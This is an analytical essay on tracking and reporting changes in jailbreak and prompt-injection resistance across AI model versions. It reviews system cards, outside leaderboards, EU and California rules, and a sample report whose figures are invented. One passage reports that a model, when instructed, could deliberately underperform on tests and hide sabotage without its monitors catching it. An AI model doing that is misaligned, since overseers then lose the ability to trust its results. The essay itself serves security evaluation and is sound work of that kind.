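In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* drew wide attention to changes in models that keep the same name by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers appeared to fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

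Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, showed that these measures were misleading. Every number in the first test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always that it was not, so a change in the usual answer looked like a collapse in ability. The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its code. The coding test ran these marks as part of the program, so even correct code failed. Chen and colleagues later added non-prime numbers to the first test, and measured accuracy then fell less, from 84% in March to 51% in June.

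The criticism is right about the model's ability, but a change can matter to customers even if the model is no worse. Customer software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have broken in June.

Chen and colleagues also tried a well-known role-play jailbreak with 100 sensitive questions. GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 100% to 96%. GPT-4 therefore became much more resistant to this jailbreak, but GPT-3.5 hardly improved.

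Providers have become more open about updates since then. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations. Customers still have to rely on the provider to notice that a change matters.

A customer can check for unannounced changes to a model by sending it the same small set of prompts every day. Prompts that the model refuses about half the time are the most useful, because even a small shift in the model will change the results. Prompts that it always refuses may show nothing until the shift is large. With 50 such half-refused prompts and ten replies to each, a difference in the refusal rate of more than about 6 percentage points between two days is unlikely to be luck. The 500 replies can be counted separately because the customer only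 wants to know whether the answers to these 50 prompts have changed, not how the model would handle other attacks.

Daily testing will still produce false alarms. At a 5% threshold, a model that never changes will set off about 18 a year. If the customer acts only on alarms that occur two days in a row, and the daily results are independent, that number falls to about one a year. After an alarm, the customer should rerun the full attack suite, because the daily prompts can show that something has changed, but not whether security has improved or worsened.

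## Reporting improvements and regressions

Most people choosing between two model versions never attack either one themselves, so they rely on what the developer publishes. To check a claimed change in security, they need the attack success rate (ASR) of both versions, the number of prompts, a margin of error and the test conditions. Developers often leave out at least one of these.

### What developers publish

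OpenAI often reports results for several past versions side by side, which can reveal a slow decline. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI tested only the change from GPT-5.3 Instant for statistical significance and found no significant change for sexual content involving minors. But the share of unsafe replies in that category rose with every release in the table, from 7.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 9.2%, 15.5% and then 19.0%. Each increase may be too small to distinguish from noise, but together they brought the rate to two and a half times what it was three releases earlier.

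Readers can't check whether chance could explain the longer decline, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts. The same card gives the size of a virology test (350 questions) but not of the sets in its main safety tables, and it shows the jailbreak results only as a chart.

Anthropic reports prompt injection results by type of agent and number of attempts. For Claude Opus 5, it gave the number of scenarios, the attempts allowed in each, and results with and without reasoning or extra safeguards. Readers can use these to work out how often a single attempt succeeds and in how many scenarios at least one does. Anthropic also warns when an older model's score isn't comparable, as it did for Sonnet 4.6.

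Google has reported a model's safety as a change from the previous model. In its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google reported that the model did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on two automated tests, by 4.1% for text prompts and 9.6% for prompts with images. The tests measured how often replies broke Google's content rules, not how well the model resisted jailbreaks. Google attributed part of the regression to false alarms. It also acknowledged a tension between following instructions and refusing harmful ones.

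Google deserves credit for publishing a regression, but it gave no violation rate for either model, so readers can't tell how serious the regression was. If the reported 9.6% increase is in percentage points, the violation rate could have risen from 2% to 11.6%, almost six times as high, or from 40% to 49.6%, about a quarter higher. If the increase is relative to the old rate, a 2% rate would have risen only to about 2.2%.

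Google used the same format for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, violations fell by 10.4% for text prompts and rose by 3.1% for prompts with images. Google said it had improved its tests, so the results were not comparable with those in earlier model cards. Readers therefore can't add up the changes reported in each card to track Gemini's safety over several releases.

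| | Absolute rates | Number of prompts | Uncertainty | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant | Yes, but jailbreaks only in a chart | Not for the main safety tables | Asterisks for significant changes in one table | Content tests ran without the product's safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Yes | Scenarios and tries for agent tests | Margins of error for some tests | Safeguards, reasoning and system prompt stated for many tests |
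| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | No, only changes | No | No | Brief descriptions of the tests |

Other developers' documents are harder to use for comparing versions. xAI's August 2025 card for Grok 4 gave absolute rates rounded to whole percentage points. That is too coarse for comparing versions of a secure model, because a doubling from 0.2% to 0.4% would appear as 0% both times. Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4 described the company's red-teaming but gave no success rates.

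Among Chinese developers, Moonshot AI tested Kimi K2 against several kinds of jailbreak in July 2025 and published the results beside those of DeepSeek and Qwen models. The comparison helps a customer choose between companies, but not between Kimi K2 and an earlier Kimi model. Alibaba's May 2025 technical report on Qwen3 compared it with earlier Qwen models on many ability tests but no jailbreak tests. Outside testers found that an old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

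### How developers word a regression

GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant against jailbreaks that adapt over a conversation. OpenAI called these results "directional rather than definitive" and said it expected them to change as it improved the test and its models. Some caution is reasonable because the score reflects the worst case over many attempts.

Even a "directional" result suggests that the new model is easier to jailbreak. Noise could have made the regression look smaller or larger than it was, so it is no reason to assume that nothing changed. OpenAI could have shown how uncertain the result was by repeating the test and publishing the range of scores.

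The card is less convincing about harmful requests that include an image. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant as "on par" with GPT-5.3 Instant and says that the minor regressions have "low statistical significance". The share of unsafe replies rose in all four categories:

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Extremism | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Self-harm | 0.7% | 1.8% |
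| Erotic content | 0.0% | 1.0% |

If each category were equally likely to get better or worse, all four would get worse about 6% of the time. Seeing all four get worse is therefore weak evidence of a general decline, but it is a reason to test the categories together, which is more sensitive than testing each separately. A lack of significance does not justify the term "on par", or "comparable" in the main table.

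OpenAI was less cautious about some of the improvements in the same card. It wrote that GPT-5.5 Instant "improves over" its predecessor by 1.8 points on a health test, without giving a margin of error or a significance test. But it treated improvements and regressions alike in its main table of content rules. The score for nonviolent illicit behaviour rose by three points, and OpenAI called that category "comparable" too.

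OpenAI reported a regression much more plainly for GPT-6 Astra, writing that the model's monitorability "has decreased" relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour, here mainly by reading its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being caught, and it could sometimes hide sabotage.

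OpenAI adds that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. This is a fair caveat about what Astra would do on its own, but it is less reassuring about security, because an attacker who has jailbroken the model could also tell it to evade monitoring.

The same overview calls Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks and prompt injection, without figures or caveats. The full system card supports the claim with results that also come from adversarial tests, but OpenAI doesn't treat that as a reason to discount them.

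Vague words for the size of a change cause a similar problem. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers "somewhat more often" than recent models could mean a 10% rise or a doubling. One way to check cautious wording about a worse result is to ask whether the developer would have called the same change in the other direction an improvement. If so, the evidence is strong enough to report a regression.

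### Outside trackers

Outside organisations can avoid some of these problems by running the same tests on each release. But there is "no agreed way" to judge safeguards or compare them across models, as noted in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research centre GovAI. Three recent series of tests each measure something different.

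In early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Its scores are absolute rates. For example, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Coverage is uneven, with 16 results for Astra, nine for Sol and eight for Neon, so readers comparing two versions first need to check that both have results on the same benchmark.

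The tracker also reports on public contests. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A contest like this can compare two versions fairly if it includes both.

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that they stay out of training data. However, the benchmarks use attacks from the contests, and Gray Swan has shared contest attacks with the developers that took part. This can give those developers' next versions an advantage over models from developers that didn't take part.

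Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Its *Latest News* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its security platform, and that it has raised $40 million from investors. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* explains that the company sells pre-release testing, including comparisons between checkpoints. In December it added a prompt injection result for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet"; Cygnet is its own line of hardened models. These ties are a good reason to look for the same change in another organisation's tests, though they don't show that any score is wrong, and the company publishes an independence policy.

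The prompt injection benchmark is now in version 2.0. Gray Swan dates its charts and keeps a log of changes, which helps readers avoid comparing an old model's score on the first version with a new model's score on the second.

The newest series is the Safety Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 with 56 models. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes how the index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether models still refuse requests under common attacks. Developers can train on the public tests.

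The index also combines two quantities that a security comparison should keep apart, refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. Suppose refusals count twice as much. The old version refuses 96% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, and the new version refuses 94% and answers 92%. The scores are

old: (2 × 96 + 80) / 3 = 90.7

new: (2 × 94 + 92) / 3 = 93.3

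The new version scores higher on the index even though the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse rose by half, from 4% to 6%. Readers should compare the refusal rates as well as the index.

Test conditions depend on how a developer releases its model. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's service, but runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers. This is sensible, because an attacker can do the same. But if a developer published one version's weights and kept the next version closed, some of the change in score could come from the added classifiers.

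Artificial Analysis developed the index's list of risks with partners including NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both make models, and Gray Swan. The index leaves out subjects on which the right answer is a matter of judgement, which limits how much a partner could influence what counts as harmful. It also leaves out many attacks that a business would care about, such as those that make an agent misuse its tools.

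FAR.AI's leaderboard has the narrowest coverage. It tests four companies' flagship models on weapons and hacking, using jailbreaks that don't adapt to the model's replies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes running 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen by an expert. A combination counts as a "universal jailbreak" if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a subject such as biology.

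The first edition includes three older models, among them xAI's Grok 4.3. The expert's attacks yielded ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, they yielded about as many or more against Grok 4.5. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall against Grok 4.5 than against Grok 4.3. The new version is therefore a clear improvement for a customer worried only about biological weapons, but not for one worried about hacking.

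The 75% threshold makes the count sensitive to grading errors. In a check of 600 replies, the graders counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but they missed 23.6% of successes overall and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. A jailbreak that works on 90% of requests against Grok 4.3 would therefore score about 69% and fall below the threshold. If the graders missed only 15% of successes against Grok 4.5, the same jailbreak would score about 77% and count. The check did not include Grok 4.5, so the graders' error rate on its replies is unknown.

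Timm and colleagues argue that such errors don't affect comparisons between models. Their argument is convincing for the gap between Grok 4.5, where random search found 63 universal jailbreaks, and Claude Fable 5, where it found none, but less so for a small difference between two versions of Grok.

The leaderboard can't detect improvements in the best-defended models, because neither search found a universal jailbreak in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, or in the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A small regression could also go unnoticed, because a jailbreak that works on 60% of requests doesn't count as universal.

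FAR.AI is a nonprofit, though it also red-teams frontier models. It withholds details of the successful jailbreaks from the public, but it showed developers an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. This may help their next versions do better on the same test. FAR.AI plans to revise its method over time, and the first edition already uses different settings for different models. The testers let Grok 4.5 write up to 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) per reply, but left Grok 4.3 at the original limit of 8,192. This difference probably mattered little, because they found signs of possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

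### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter concerns only a small number of companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta declined. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking the Act.

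*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires some testing throughout a model's life. Developers can choose "trigger points" for lighter evaluations, which may be automated, based on things such as elapsed time, added training or wider access. They must do a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and repeat it if something materially undermines their earlier reasons for finding the risks acceptable, though they may reuse any parts that still apply.

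A serious loss of security could also trigger a review of the developer's whole risk framework. Samwald and colleagues list "materially less effective" safeguards as one of the grounds for such a review. But the developer reports its assessments to the EU's AI Office, so the public may never see the comparison between model versions.

A developer has fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), or publish a summary of its report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

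To qualify, a new version must not raise materially different risks from the older model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the test relies partly on comparable benchmark results. These benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, so a version that is no more capable than its predecessor but easier to jailbreak could pass that part of the test. The code also requires that the new version have no known differences, including in its safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk.

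Because of the word "known", a developer that has measured a jailbreak regression should not be able to claim the exemption, but one that never ran the comparison might. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, published by FAR.AI, the speaker calls the clause on safer models "pretty broad ranging". Sparing developers from repeating every test for a trivial update is sensible, but a paired comparison on a few hundred attacks takes little effort. The AI Office could ask for one before accepting that a new version is as safe as the old one.

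California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and a system card can serve as the report. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators in them.

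SB 53 lets large developers decide whether a change is substantial and explain in their own safety frameworks how they do so. OpenAI published safety results for its October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which kept their names, but another company might decide that a similar update needs no report. SB 53 also doesn't require an attack success rate or any comparison with the predecessor, so a developer can comply without telling customers that the new version is easier to break.

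### A one-page report of a version change

The following report contains what a reader needs to check a comparison between versions. The model, the dates and all the numbers are invented.

| Heron 2.1 compared with Heron 2 | |
|---|---|
| Main result | Heron 2.1 resists prompt injection better. It is easier to jailbreak, mainly for help with fraud. A new filter makes up for most of that in the released product. |
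| Versions | Snapshots of 12 March and 7 September 2026. Most customers now use Heron 2. |
| Settings | Same system prompt, tools, reasoning effort and temperature |
| Attacks | Each test has 1,000 prompts, none of them used to train either version. The adaptive attacker practised on neither version and gets 15 attempts per request. Other tests allow one. |
| Rule for success | Prompt injection: the agent carries out the attacker's action. Jailbreaks: the reply is harmful and specific enough to use. |
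| Grader | One model snapshot graded both versions. On 300 hand-labelled replies from each, it missed 9% of successes for Heron 2 and 11% for Heron 2.1, and wrongly counted 1% of failures for both. |
| Test recognition | Heron 2 mentioned a possible test in 8% of conversations, Heron 2.1 in 11%. |

The margins in the results are 95% confidence intervals from the paired comparison. The last column lets readers recalculate them.

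| Test | Heron 2 | Heron 2.1 | Change in points | Prompts that succeeded only on Heron 2 / only on 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt injections, no safeguards | 6.2% | 3.1% | −3.1 ± 1.4 | 42 / 11 |
| Fixed jailbreaks, no safeguards | 4.0% | 4.4% | +0.4 ± 1.0 | 10 / 14 |
| Adaptive jailbreaks, no safeguards | 12.0% | 19.0% | +7.0 ± 2.2 | 30 / 100 |
| Adaptive jailbreaks, full product | 3.5% | 3.8% | +0.3 ± 0.9 | 10 / 13 |
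| Harmless requests refused, full product | 2.1% | 2.9% | +0.8 ± 0.9 | 7 / 15 (refusals) |

| Decision and limits | |
|---|---|
| Where the regression is | Of the adaptive attacker's 70 extra successes, 57 concern fraud. Its success rate on the 250 fraud requests rose from 9.6% to 32.4%. |
| Limit set before testing | In both full-product tests, the whole interval must lie below +2 points. |
| Decision | Release with the fraud filter. The regression in the model itself remains open, and the next version must be tested with the filter off. |
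| Who should wait | Customers who run the model without the filter |
| Not tested | Images, and languages other than English |
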